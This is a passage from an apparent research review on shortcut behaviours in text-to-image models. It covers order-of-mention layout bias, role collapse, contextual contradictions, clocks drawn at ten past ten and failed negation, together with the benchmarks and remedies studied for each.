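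The two findings are compatible because knowing where each noun appears in the sentence is different from knowing how the objects should be arranged in the scene. To recognize that the two prompts are equivalent, the model has to combine the positions of both nouns with the meaning of "left" or "right". The encoder can pass this information to the image network without combining it. Putting the first-named object on the left is much simpler, since the network only has to compare the positions of the two nouns. An image network can therefore be very good at this shortcut even if it is poor at the full calculation.

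The remedy in *CoMPaSS* also tests this account. It trains the model on pictures with unambiguous layouts and adds a module that supplies each token's position again in every layer that combines text and image information. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the new pictures alone raised accuracy on GenEval's position prompts from 7% to 36%, and adding the position signal raised it to 51%. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, accuracy rose from 3% to 36% with the pictures and to 46% with both. Most of the gain came from better training data, but these U-Nets evidently also had difficulty using the order information in the encoder's vectors. A clearer position signal could also strengthen the left-first default on prompts that state no relation, which these scores do not measure.

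### From a word to a region of the picture

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small diffusion transformers from scratch to see how an image network turns words into locations. Each of their 10,000 pictures showed a red shape and a blue shape in random places on a grey background. The captions gave the spatial relation between the shapes, as in "red square is to the lower left of blue triangle", and sometimes left out the colours.

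One set of models received a fixed random vector for each word in place of an encoder's output. These vectors carried no information about the word's meaning or context, but the researchers added a standard code for its position in the sentence. The largest of these models drew the correct relation in 84.3% of pictures, compared with 80.8% for an equivalent model with T5.

Without the position code, accuracy fell to 20.7%. The model still drew both shapes in 85.9% of pictures, but put the right colours on the right shapes in only 41.5%. These losses are close to what would result from two independent 50/50 guesses, one about which colour belongs to which shape and the other about which shape the relation applies to. The model therefore needed position information for this task but did not need knowledge of language.

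Wang and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. A head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. In the model with random vectors, two heads were mainly responsible.

The relation head, in an early layer, links locations in the picture to the relation word. Its query depends on a patch's position, and its key depends on the word. For "above", the match between the two is strongest at the top of the picture and weakens steadily towards the bottom. For "below and to the right", the pattern is the sum of the patterns for the two directions. The head uses this gradient to write a tag onto the patches where the first-named shape should go. It is active from the first denoising step, when the picture is still pure noise.

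Two layers later, the object head uses these tags. Patches tagged for the first-named shape attend to that shape's word, and the head supplies them with the shape's visual features. This happens mainly between the fourth and eighth of 14 denoising steps. The random word vectors hold no other information about order, so the position code must determine which shape the head treats as first.

Two kinds of intervention support this account. Blocking the relation head's access to the relation word cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, while blocking other heads made almost no difference. Blocking the object head's access to the shape words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. The researchers also fed the relation head's output directly into the object head, together with the location codes. The tagged locations then attended to the word "square", which they did only weakly without the tag. The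 33% accuracy that remained after blocking the relation head suggests that other parts of the network carry some information about the relation, and the researchers found several weaker heads that link the second shape to the relation word.

These models had no left-first rule to learn, because the shapes were in random places and the captions stated the relation. But in the filtered web data, when a caption joins two things with "and" or "with", the first-named thing is on the left almost nine times out of ten. A relation head trained on such data could learn, by the same mechanism, to treat "and" much like "to the left of". Training the same small models on "and" captions with a left-first skew would test this hypothesis.

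### The T5 route and the filler word

Models with T5 learned the same task differently. Blocking access to the relation word had little effect. Blocking the second shape word lowered the accuracy of shapes, colour binding and relations by 50%, and blocking the first lowered relation accuracy by 15%. T5 had already mixed the relation into the vectors for the shapes, so the image network could get both the shape and the layout from a single word.

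Wang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the second shape word's vector came from each part of the caption. The spatial relation accounted for about 12% in T5's output and 21% after the image network's first processing of the text, which suggests that the network amplifies it. They also edited the vector by subtracting the component for "lower left" and adding three times the component for "lower right". The shapes moved accordingly and kept their forms and colours.

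This route was fragile. The table shows relation accuracy for the largest models on five versions of the caption, the first of which has the same form as the training captions.

| Form of the caption | Random vectors (%) | CLIP (%) | T5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| square is above circle | 84.3 | 75.9 | 80.8 |
| square is above the circle | 86.2 | 78.2 | 49.8 |
| square above circle | 82.3 | 76.2 | 60.8 |
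| square above the circle | 84.2 | 76.8 | 40.0 |
| the square is above the circle | 83.3 | 79.4 | 52.9 |

Adding one "the" to the prompt lowered the T5 model's score by 31 percentage points, although the model still drew the right shapes in the right colours. The extra word shifts the vector for the second shape, partly in the same direction as the component for "left". As a result, the first-named shape moved about 33 pixels left relative to the other in a picture 128 pixels wide.

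This leftward shift resembles the left-first default but has a different cause. The training pictures favoured neither side, so the shift comes from an accidental overlap between two directions in T5's vectors. It appeared in all four T5 models that Wang and colleagues tested, including two trained with different settings, and in none of the CLIP models. Some of the left-right bias in large generators could therefore come from the encoder rather than the captions. However, such an overlap is unlikely to explain a default that appears in nine generators with various encoders.

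Wang and colleagues attribute the fragility to reading everything from one word. But the CLIP models also took the relation mainly from the second shape word, and the filler word did not harm them. The problem may therefore be how T5 arranges its vectors rather than the reliance on a single word.

With both random vectors and T5, the models learned to draw the right colours first, then the right shapes, then the right colour on each shape and finally the right relation. Relations came last even though layout probably has a strong concept signal, likely because the model has to combine several words to use a stated relation. A rule based on word order needs only the positions of two nouns, so a model might learn it sooner, but this experiment could not show that.

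### What the small models leave open

The small models with T5 relied on context that large diffusion transformers seem able to do without. The difference may come from the training captions. Wang and colleagues' captions followed a rigid pattern, so the second shape word always carried the relation in the same way. Web captions vary too much for this signal to be reliable, so a large model may have to use word meanings and positions instead. Spingarn and colleagues' experiments show only that simplified vectors are often sufficient, and a model might still use context when it is available.

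The one test on a full-size model is inconclusive. Wang and colleagues applied their methods to PixArt-Sigma, a publicly available generator with a T5 encoder, and found that it could draw spatial relations at all reliably for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects. For its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information was in the relation word and some was in the nouns, which looks like a mixture of the two routes. They also found three heads that seemed to respond to relations, but one prompt is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

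Two further differences limit what we can learn from the small models about the left-first default. They use plain cross-attention, while FLUX-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 use joint attention. They were also trained only on captions that specified the layout, so they cannot show what a network does when the caption has no relation word. Nobody appears to have searched for the attention heads that carry order of mention in FLUX-dev or Qwen-Image.

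### The first steps settle the layout

The relation head's activity at the first step suggests that a model chooses the layout before any object is visible. To test the timing in FLUX-dev, Zhang and colleagues selected 500 cases in which the layout followed the order of mention. They generated each picture again, swapping the two names in the prompt after a given number of steps and keeping everything else the same. They counted how often the final layout followed the new order.

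In a second experiment, the program started each picture from a neutral prompt that did not name the two things separately, such as "two people in a park". At a later step, it switched to the full prompt, such as "a man and a woman in a park". The table gives the results of both experiments for A before B and B before A.

| Step of the switch | Layout follows the swapped order: A first to B first (%) | Layout follows the swapped order: B first to A first (%) | Homogenization after neutral start: A first | Homogenization after neutral start: B first |
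|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | – | – | 89.9 | 85.0 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 23.0 | 28.8 | 31.1 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 17.8 | 21.8 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 5.5 | 27.2 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 34.1 | 27.1 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 39.1 | 41.6 |

Swapping the names after one step changed the layout in only about a quarter of cases, and swapping them after five steps changed it in about 2%. The original order therefore has most of its effect on the layout in the first step. Zhang and colleagues do not report the total number of steps, so it is unclear what fraction of the process these steps represent. Their results also cover only one model.

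This agrees with Ho and colleagues' earlier observation that broad features appear before details. It also explains why a late correction fails. Once a large pale shape has begun to form on the left, later steps refine it into whatever best fits both the prompt and the existing picture. Swapping two half-formed figures would mean undoing work that the remaining steps build on.

### What the initial noise contributes

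Apart from the prompt, only the initial noise differs from one picture to another. If some starting noises strongly favored one layout, they would produce that layout whichever thing the prompt named first. The baseline scores limit how often this can happen. A score of 89.9 means that the first-named thing was on the left in about 95% of pictures, and 85.0 means about 92.5%. If both sets of pictures drew on the same kind of noise, at least 87% of starting noises must put A on the left when the prompt names A first and B on the left when it names B first. The noise could fix the layout regardless of order in at most 13% of cases.

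The noise has much more influence on the layout when generation starts with a neutral prompt. Switching to the full prompt at step 2 cut the homogenization scores from 89.9 to 21.8 and from 85.0 to 15.7. The lower scores correspond to splits of about 61 to 39 and 58 to 42. The model could therefore produce varied layouts, but the order cue normally overrode the small differences in the noise that would have led to them.

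### Why a later switch works less well

The best time to switch was step 2. Switching after one step leaves some layouts undecided, so the order of the names can still influence them. The reason the scores rise again after step 2 is less obvious, since word order should have even less influence on the layout by then.

Suppose that after a given step, word order can still decide the layout in a share $r$ of pictures, and noise splits the rest evenly. The first-named thing is then on the left in a share $r + (1-r)/2$ of pictures, which gives a homogenization score of exactly $100r$. If the swapping experiment measures $r$, the two halves of the table should roughly agree. Averaged over the two orders, the figures are close at step 1 (24 and 30) and step 2 (16 and 19). The puzzle begins at step 3, where they are 8 and 24, and at step 5 they are 2 and 40.

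Zhang and colleagues do not explain the rise. The neutral prompt may fix the two figures' positions but not their identities. When the full prompt arrives, the model would still have to make one figure the man and the other the woman, and word order could influence that choice without moving either figure. In the swapping experiment, by contrast, the figures already had identities, and the new prompt had to reverse them.

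A second possibility is that the neutral prompt produces figures with a consistent difference, such as a taller one on the left, and the model might then turn that figure into the man regardless of whom the prompt names first. The homogenization score would rise in either case. Counting how often the man is on the left for each word order would distinguish the two explanations.

The neutral start is a remedy that needs no training, but someone has to write a suitable neutral prompt, which is easy for a man and a woman and harder for a laptop and an elephant. Zhang and colleagues report only its effect on homogenization. They do not show whether it would help with a clock or a keyboard, where an even split between layouts would be no better than guessing. Timing matters for other failures too, and changing the prompt from stage to stage can also help with unusual scenes.

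### Does the type of image network matter?

SDXL is the only model in OTS-Bench known to have failed with context-free vectors, and it also has the lowest homogenization score, 52.6. These results may be related: if a U-Net depends on the context mixed in by the encoder and cannot easily read a bare position tag, it may also be worse at learning a rule based on position. U-Nets improved when *CoMPaSS* supplied the position again in every layer, which is consistent with this explanation.

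SDXL's low score could have many other causes. It is one of the two oldest models in the benchmark, it uses CLIP encoders instead of T5 or a language model, and its training captions and guidance settings differ from those of newer systems. SDXL may also often omit the second-named animal, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 does, and the score excludes those pictures.

The results for real-world layouts count against the hypothesis. On clocks, keyboards and similar scenes, SDXL's order effect was larger than FLUX-dev's or Qwen-Image's. A U-Net that could barely read word order should have shown a smaller effect there as well. A fairer comparison would train a small U-Net and a small transformer with the same encoder on the same skewed captions, then measure how often each puts the first-named shape on the left. Spingarn and colleagues did similar training with balanced captions.

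## When common scenes override what the prompt says

Unlike the left-first rule, which depends only on which noun comes first, other shortcuts depend on the specific words in the prompt. If a word or pair of words nearly always accompanies one kind of scene in the training data, a model may draw that scene even when the prompt describes a different one.

### Who chases whom

Malakouti and Kovashka built the RoleBench benchmark from ten actions: chasing, riding, throwing, holding, following, feeding, pulling, lifting, carrying and kissing. Each action has a common direction, such as a cat chasing a mouse or an astronaut riding a horse, and a reversed one. The reversed version keeps the familiar participants and action, so only its direction is unusual. For every action and direction, each model generated 20 images from a plain prompt and 20 from longer prompts that spelled out positions, poses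 and gaze.

To measure role collapse, Malakouti and Kovashka compare how well a picture fits two descriptions:

$$\beta = S(\text{opposite prompt}) - S(\text{prompt given})$$

Here $S$ is VQAScore, which automatically measures how well a picture matches a text on a scale from 0 to 100. A positive $\beta$ means the picture fits the opposite prompt better than the one the model received.

| Model | β, common direction | β, reversed direction | Familiar-scene effect | Wording effect |
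|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | −26.3 | 23.1 | 24.7 | 1.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | −29.3 | 17.2 | 23.3 | 6.1 |
| SD3.5 | −33.6 | 20.9 | 27.3 | 6.4 |
| AuraFlow2 | −23.6 | 10.1 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| DALL-E 3 | −27.7 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 5.9 |

The last two columns come from the published values of $\beta$ and work like the order and grounding effects in OTS-Bench. The familiar-scene effect is half the difference between the two values and measures how much better the pictures fit the common scene, averaged over both prompts. The wording effect is minus half their sum and measures how far the prompt shifts that balance in either direction. The familiar-scene effect is at least 2.5 times the wording effect in every model. For SDXL, reversing the prompt hardly changes the result.

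VQAScore may give higher scores to familiar descriptions, which would inflate the familiar-scene effect. It may also be insensitive to who is doing what, which would shrink the wording effect. In a check on DALL-E 3 pictures, the correlation between $\beta$ and human ratings was only 0.49. The effect sizes in the table are therefore rough.

### Is rarity enough to explain the failure?

Malakouti and Kovashka suggest that models fail to draw a mouse chasing a cat because the reverse scene, a cat chasing a mouse, is very common in the training data. They argue that rarity alone doesn't explain the failure, since the same models can draw a mouse chasing a boy. That scene is also rare, but its reverse, a boy chasing a mouse, is not common in the training data.

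Their results for a larger set of such substitute scenes support the same conclusion. With detailed prompts, DALL-E 3 had a $\beta$ of −11.8 on the substitutes and −9.9 when their roles were reversed. It therefore tended to draw the correct direction in both cases, and VQAScore could detect this. The wording effect is 10.9, nearly twice its value on the main benchmark, and the familiar-scene effect is almost zero.

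The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Malakouti and Kovashka did not count how often any of these scenes occur in training captions, and they chose the substitutes partly because they expected little bias. Some substitutes, such as a boy chasing a cat or a man feeding a woman, are not rare. In others, such as a mouse chasing cheese, only one participant can act. A tighter test would compare equally rare scenes that differ only in how common their opposites are.

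### Teaching the roles separately

A model might learn a rare scene more easily in two halves if the scene's more common opposite is what gets in the way. Malakouti and Kovashka's method, ReBind, trains the model on substitutes for the rare scene and never on the scene itself. For "mouse chasing cat", a language model proposes an active substitute, which keeps the unusual actor ("mouse chasing boy"), and a passive one, which keeps the unusual target ("boy chasing cat"). DALL-E 3 draws these scenes, and a filter removes any picture that fits the opposite prompt better. The researchers then fine-tune SDXL on the remaining pictures for 1,000 steps, gradually giving more weight to the active scenes.

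Fine-tuning lowered SDXL's $\beta$ on the reversed prompts from 23.1 to 7.9, almost entirely because the pictures' fit with the common scene fell from 79.7 to 65.8. Their fit with the requested scene rose only from 56.6 to 57.9. ReBind thus made the model less likely to draw the common scene, but the model still did not reliably draw the requested one. The wording effect grew from 1.6 to 4.5 but remained small.

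When annotators compared the three highest-scoring pictures from each model, they preferred ReBind's over SDXL's in 69% of comparisons and over DALL-E 3's in 73%. However, the fit with the prompt fell modestly on common scenes, from 84.0 to 79.9.

Training directly on DALL-E 3's pictures for the common and reversed prompts reduced $\beta$ only to 14.7. DALL-E 3 often drew the common scene for both prompts, so this result does not show that substitutes are better than real examples of the rare scene. Nobody appears to have compared ReBind with training on correct pictures of the reversed scenes.

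The training also transferred poorly to different actions. Malakouti and Kovashka trained one model on substitutes for six actions and tested it on others. For following and carrying, which resemble the trained actions, $\beta$ fell from 9.5 to 5.4, but the fit with the prompt also dropped, from 54.7 to 41.9. For feeding and kissing, $\beta$ fell only from 38.3 to 36.4. The model had learned particular role assignments more than a general rule that the first noun in such a sentence is the actor.

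### Counting roles in training captions

An earlier paper, *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2023), looked for the cause in the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose training data is public. The researchers used software to search about 1.37 billion captions for combinations of subject, verb and object, such as "dog", "chase" and "ball", and found them in about a tenth of the captions. They selected 769 combinations, generated one picture for each and had five people rate how well it matched the prompt.

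They then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and used regression to relate them to the logarithms of several counts. Each number below is the expected change in rating when one count grows tenfold and the others stay the same. In the last column, the count is how often the prompt's subject appears as the object in other captions.

| Prompts | Requested relation | Opposite relation | Subject noun used as object |
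|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite never seen | +0.31 | – | −0.23 |
| Requested relation never seen | – | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.19 |
| Both seen, requested more common | +0.25 | −0.40 | −0.18 |
| Both seen, requested less common | +0.14 | −0.11 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) |

More examples of the requested relation helped wherever such examples existed. Examples of the opposite relation clearly hurt only when the prompt asked for the more common direction. In the second and fourth rows, which resemble the mouse chasing the cat, their effect was not statistically significant. Lovering and Pavlick had expected the reverse, and they acknowledge finding no strong evidence that "horse riding astronaut" fails because "astronaut riding horse" is common.

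In the second row, the noun's usual role explained more. A ball chasing a dog came out badly mainly because balls are usually the object of an action, whatever the action is. But a noun's usual role does not fully explain role collapse, because the pictures of a mouse chasing a boy and a boy chasing a cat did not fail, even though mice seldom chase and cats are seldom chased.

The two studies also measure different things. A low rating could mean that the roles are reversed or one participant is missing, whereas $\beta$ depends on which direction the picture shows. A frequent opposite could therefore change the kind of error without lowering the rating. Noise in the counts may also have hidden an effect. When the researchers checked 100 captions in which the software had found a relation, only 39 clearly contained one.

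### When one word brings its own setting

Associations can also attach to a single word. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* defines a contextual contradiction between concepts A and B as a case where the model has learned to link A with a third concept, C, that is incompatible with B. For example, butterflies often appear with flowers, so a prompt for a butterfly in a bee's hive tends to produce a butterfly on a flower, even though butterflies and hives are not themselves incompatible.

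The paper looks for these links in attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. In a picture of a howling wolf, the word "howling" is linked to the moon as well as the wolf's mouth. For "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" are linked to the area around the hand, but the link to "writing" is stronger, and the model draws a pen.

Attention maps show where a word has weight, but they don't show whether changing that weight would change the picture. Changing the prompt during generation is a better test. With "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the night sky and moon appear in the first steps, and later steps cannot undo them. When the prompt starts with a dog and a bird and switches to the wolf and bat later, the picture stays in daylight and the animals change as intended. The model can therefore draw both animals by day,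 but their usual night setting overrides "midday" while the layout is still forming.

The substitutes must have the right shape. When a rat stood in for the bat, the early steps left no room for a flying animal, and the final picture showed a sitting wolf with bat wings. Leaving an object out until later also causes problems; in one example, a snowman added to a desert at step 5 came out too small because the background already filled the picture.

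Stage-aware prompting automates this procedure. The language model GPT-4o checks the prompt for contradictions, writes up to three successive prompts and specifies the steps at which each applies. The image model needs no further training. The researchers tested the method on Whoops!, a set of 500 prompts for scenes that defy common sense; on the 100 hardest of those prompts; and on ContraBench, their own set of 40 contradictions. GPT-4o also scored the pictures from 1 to 5, and the table shows the averages multiplied by 20.

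| Model | Whoops! | Hardest 100 | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-dev | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX-dev, stage-aware | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, stage-aware | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |

GPT-4o both wrote the prompts and scored the pictures, which could favour the method, but human judges favoured it too. In a study, 61 participants judged the stage-aware picture more accurate in 81% of comparisons with FLUX-dev and 70% with Stable Diffusion 3. On simple prompts without contradictions, FLUX-dev's score hardly changed, from 93.5 to 93.1.

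The exact timing mattered little. Shifting the switches by up to one step out of 50 left the score on the hardest prompts at 62.1, and shifts of up to two steps lowered it to 58.5. Of the failures the researchers analyzed, 63.3% came from an unsuitable substitute and only 3.3% from bad timing. The remaining third involved images the model could not produce, such as an empty swimming pool and a compass with unusual directions. The method helps a model put parts it can already draw in the right setting, but it cannot add abilities the model lacks.

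### Clocks at ten past ten

Advertisements usually show watches at ten past ten, and image generators have learned to do the same. In October 2026, Cazzaniga tested 52 models for *It's Always 10:10*, using prompts for three identical clocks side by side. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of pictures.

Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. When the prompt gave the times in digits, all three clocks were right in 34% of pictures, and all three still showed 10:10 in 21%. Describing each hand's position in words did no better, at 30%. Adding a simple drawing of the three dials raised the share of correct pictures to 75% in the 18 models that accepted a drawing. Results differed greatly between models, as this selection shows.

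| Model | Clocks at 10:10, no time given | Pictures fully correct, time in digits | Pictures fully correct, with drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 4 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 of 27 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 of 27 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| FLUX.2 Max | 27 of 27 | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

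When the prompt gives no time, GPT 2.5 Sunburst now seldom draws clocks at 10:10, while Seedream 5 Pro still tends to. Neither draws 10:10 when the prompt gives another time. MAI Image 2.5 and FLUX.2 Max drew every clock at 10:10, even when the prompt gave other times. Ideogram 4.5 seldom drew 10:10 but got no picture fully right, so its main problem is turning a time into hand positions.

Nine pictures per model is a small sample, but 12 of the models gave similar results on a second platform, with 54% fully correct with digits and 81% with the drawing. AI models read the clocks without knowing the requested times. Two independent readers agreed on 96% of the clocks in the main test, but nobody has yet checked a sample of the readings they agreed on by eye.

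The drawing may help partly by making the dials simpler. But MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct pictures to nine out of nine, so it can draw times other than 10:10 when it has something to copy. In an earlier trial, another model printed the requested times as digits in the clocks' date windows but left the hands at 10:10.

### Would more varied clocks help?

Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, tested whether new training data could teach Stable Diffusion 2.1 to draw clocks showing a requested time. They fine-tuned it on 10,406 clock pictures covering nearly every minute of the 12-hour cycle, with 10:10 less common than average. When prompts gave the time as text, the fine-tuned model placed both hands within six degrees of the requested position in only 0.2–0.7% of pictures, depending on the automatic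 clock reader used. Choosing a time at random would succeed in about 0.4% of cases, since three of the 720 possible minutes count as correct.

The same pictures worked much better when the researchers replaced the written time with a special token for each hand. They describe an angle $\theta$ by the pair

$$\phi(\theta) = (\sin\theta,\ \cos\theta)$$

which changes smoothly all the way round the dial, so 11:59 and 12:00 have nearly the same description. A small network turns these numbers into tokens for the text encoder. For part of the training, the researchers also restricted each token's attention to the area containing its hand. The model then succeeded in 63–78% of pictures, again depending on the reader. Without the restrictions on attention, accuracy was only about 10%.

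Removing the correlation was therefore not enough to correct the clocks, at least in Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older model. It apparently had no usable link between written times and hand angles, whereas FLUX-dev and Qwen-Image seemed to recover layouts they had already learned when the task was mirrored pictures. Güzelant and colleagues do not say whether text-only training made 10:10 less frequent, so the training may have weakened the bias toward that time without teaching the model to set the hands.

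### The wine glass and the missing slice

Image models are also known for drawing wine glasses half full, even when the prompt asks for a full one. Artificial Analysis' *Full Glass of Wine* contains a test prompt for a realistic glass "filled to the brim", and Cazzaniga mentions the same problem, but neither reports success rates. There appears to be no published measurement across current models, so it is unclear which ones still do this.

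In the closest measured case to the reported wine-glass failures, Güzelant and colleagues asked four older generators for pizzas, pies and similar round objects with only a stated percentage remaining. The models usually produced a whole object or a conventional slice. About 20% of the results were within ten percentage points of the request, no better than always drawing half, and the requested and drawn amounts had virtually no correlation. This result makes the wine-glass failures plausible but does not test them directly, because a wine glass has a fill level instead of an angle.

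### Objects the prompt says to leave out

Captions usually name things that are in the picture. A model can therefore do well in training by treating each noun or adjective as something to draw, but this shortcut fails on prompts like "a desk without a lamp". *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) measured such failures with matched prompts, such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". The cup had to appear in both images, so a model could not pass the second prompt by leaving it out.

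Across 11 model configurations, average accuracy for colours was 85.0% on the positive prompts and 31.3% on the negated ones. Missing or extra objects can explain only part of the failures on negated prompts. If these errors were no more common than on the positive prompts, they caused at most 15 percentage points of the failures, and more than half of the pictures for negated prompts showed the forbidden colour. A cup drawn without any colour instruction would presumably be red far less often, so "non-red" seems to make red more likely. Elfatairy and colleagues did not include prompts without a colour instruction, which would settle the question.

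The drop was 17 points when prompts negated a material, but under three when they said two objects were not near each other. However, a model can satisfy some negated relations by accident, and the automatic scoring counted some ambiguous layouts as correct. Scores on relations are therefore weaker evidence than scores on materials of whether models can handle negation.

For *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of images of everyday objects and scenes, one from a positive prompt and one from its negated version. People still saw the excluded thing or property in 87.3% of the images that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512 produced from negated prompts. In only three of 600 pairs did it appear for the negated prompt but not for the positive one. The models thus seem to ignore the negation rather than reverse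 the meanings of the two prompts.

The three open models responded most to familiar antonyms, such as "clean" and "dirty", and least to grammatical negation, such as "no streetlights". An antonym names what the model should draw, so a model that draws whatever the prompt mentions can still produce the right picture.

GPT-Image-1.5 responded about 3.5 times as strongly to negation as the average open model on the same prompts, but it scored only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The scoring is harsh because the automatic judges often missed successes that people recognised. The tendency persists in several models from the past year or so, but neither study tested the leading models of late 2026, so its strength in those is unknown.

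### Can a better text encoder fix negation?

Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to recognise negation, such as the difference between "red" and "not red". Overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs used different guidance strengths, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result gives little reason to expect that changing the encoder alone would help much.

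*SpaceVLM* (2025) reports a better result with GALIP, an image generator that receives the whole prompt as a single vector. Removing the negated concept from that vector gave up to 37% higher accuracy on 107 negated prompts than the alternatives tested. This is harder in Stable Diffusion, which receives a sequence of vectors. Even if the vector for "without" carries the right information, the vector for "lamp" remains in the sequence, and the image network still has to combine the two.

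### How these cues differ from order of mention

The same left-first rule can affect almost any pair of objects, so training on mirrored pictures of some pairs can weaken it for others. Associations between words and scenes are more specific, and ReBind's training on chasing and riding did little to help with feeding and kissing. Mirroring a picture of a cat chasing a mouse doesn't counter the association either, because the cat is still chasing the mouse.

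| Shortcut | What the model relies on | Data most likely to weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Left-first layout | Which noun comes first | The same caption with both layouts |
| Role collapse | The combination of participants and action | The same participants in both roles, across many actions |
| Contextual contradiction | A word's usual setting | The same subject in varied settings |
| Clocks at 10:10 | The word "clock" or "watch" | Varied times, with a usable link from time to angle |
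| Failed negation | The presence of a word in the prompt | Matched captions with and without negation |

Most of the entries in the last column are inferences from the experiments above and have not been fully tested. They extend the idea of completeness from positions to roles and settings. If a noun appears in only one role or setting, the model gets no training signal to separate the noun from that role or setting. Reordering the nouns in existing captions might fix the left-first rule, but it would not help with roles, because each reversed role needs a new picture.

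Removing every such association would be a mistake. If a prompt asks for a polar bear without naming a setting, snow is a sensible choice. A strong expectation about who chases whom also helps a model that parses sentence structure poorly, since the common direction is usually what people want. The habit of placing the first-named object on the left is much less useful, because it has little to do with how real scenes look.

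A model can keep a useful default without letting it override the prompt. Seedream 5 Pro drew 24 of 27 clocks at 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, but when the prompt specified a time, all 27 clocks showed it correctly.

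## Telling a shortcut from grounded reasoning

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could easily draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman (2022) concluded in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* that its pictures of spoons in cups probably came from training on many such scenes, not from understanding "in" or "on".

That may be right, but these two prompts are not enough to show it. A cup on a spoon is rare and hard to draw, so a model that interpreted the sentence correctly might still fail. To show that a shortcut caused the failure, an experiment has to vary the cue and the meaning separately and rule out other causes.

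### Four tests and what they exclude

| Test | Example | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the cue, keep the meaning | "a cat left of a dog" and "a dog right of a cat" | Rarity of the scene and inability to draw it, since both prompts ask for the same picture | The model may be guessing |
| Keep the cue, change the meaning | "a cat left of a dog" and "a cat right of a dog" | Guessing, if the layout never changes | The model may be unable to draw one of the scenes |
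| Set the cue against the evidence | "9 and 3 on a clock" and "3 and 9 on a clock" | Ignorance, if reversing the order pushes accuracy well below 50% | The judge or the answer key may be wrong |
| Intervene on the suspected cause | Training on mirrored pictures | Another feature that merely accompanies the cue | The training may have changed something else as well |

None of these tests rules out a faulty judge. Errors that affect both prompts equally cancel out when researchers subtract one score from the other. But a judge that shares the image model's bias toward typical images will make more errors on the unusual prompt, and the subtraction will exaggerate the effect. Researchers also need to check separately for ambiguity, by testing whether people agree on what the prompt means.

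The evidence for the left-first rule is unusually strong because Zhang and colleagues tested conflicting prompts and also intervened on both the training data and the generation process. Researchers have also tested role collapse with conflicting prompts and partly controlled for rarity with the example of a mouse chasing a boy, but nobody has shown its cause as directly.

### Two ways to describe one layout

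*Benchmarking Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation* (Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues, 2022) is an early large-scale test of equivalent phrasings. Its 25,280 prompts each place one of 80 everyday objects to the left of, to the right of, above or below another. Each model generated four images per prompt. An object detector located the two objects, and a program compared the positions of their centres.

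The VISOR score counts a picture as correct only if it contains both objects from the prompt in the right layout. A second version covers only the pictures that contain both objects, so it separates wrong layouts from missing objects. DALL-E 2 drew both objects in 63.9% of its pictures, and 59.3% of those had the right layout.

Gokhale and colleagues then checked whether equivalent prompts, such as "a cat above a dog" and "a dog below a cat", produced the same layout. Consistency ranged from 48.5% for DALL-E 2 to 66.3% for CogView2. They conclude that rephrasing a prompt can strongly influence the layout.

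But guessing would produce much the same result. If every DALL-E 2 picture had an independent 59.3% chance of being right, the pictures for two equivalent prompts would agree in $0.593^2 + 0.407^2$, or about 52%, of cases. A strict left-first rule would never produce agreement on the left-right prompts, because it would put the cat on the left for "a cat to the left of a dog" and the dog on the left for "a dog to the right of a cat".

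The same data can also be used to test changes in meaning while the order of the objects stays fixed. A model following a left-first rule should do much better on "A to the left of B" than on "A to the right of B". Among pictures that contained both objects, DALL-E 2 was right 56.5% of the time for each phrasing. Its order effect was therefore zero and its grounding effect was 13 points, so it was mostly guessing. In the six other models with separate figures for left and right, the two accuracies differed by less than four points.

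This does not contradict the large order effects in OTS-Bench. OTS-Bench tested older models, and stating the side seems to remove most of the effect of order, as it did in the test by Gu and colleagues.

### Whose left?

"Left" can mean the viewer's left or the left of a person in the picture. FoR-T2I, the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, uses this ambiguity to test whether a model follows the word or its meaning. Each pair of prompts describes the same layout, once from the viewer's standpoint and once from that of a person or object in the scene, so the layout's rarity or difficulty cannot explain a difference in results between the two. The prompts are not ambiguous, because each one names the standpoint.

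The table gives the average accuracy of the 22 models in placing the object.

| Where the person's left or right falls in the picture | Viewer's standpoint (%) | Person's or object's standpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On the same side | 66.0 | 60.6 |
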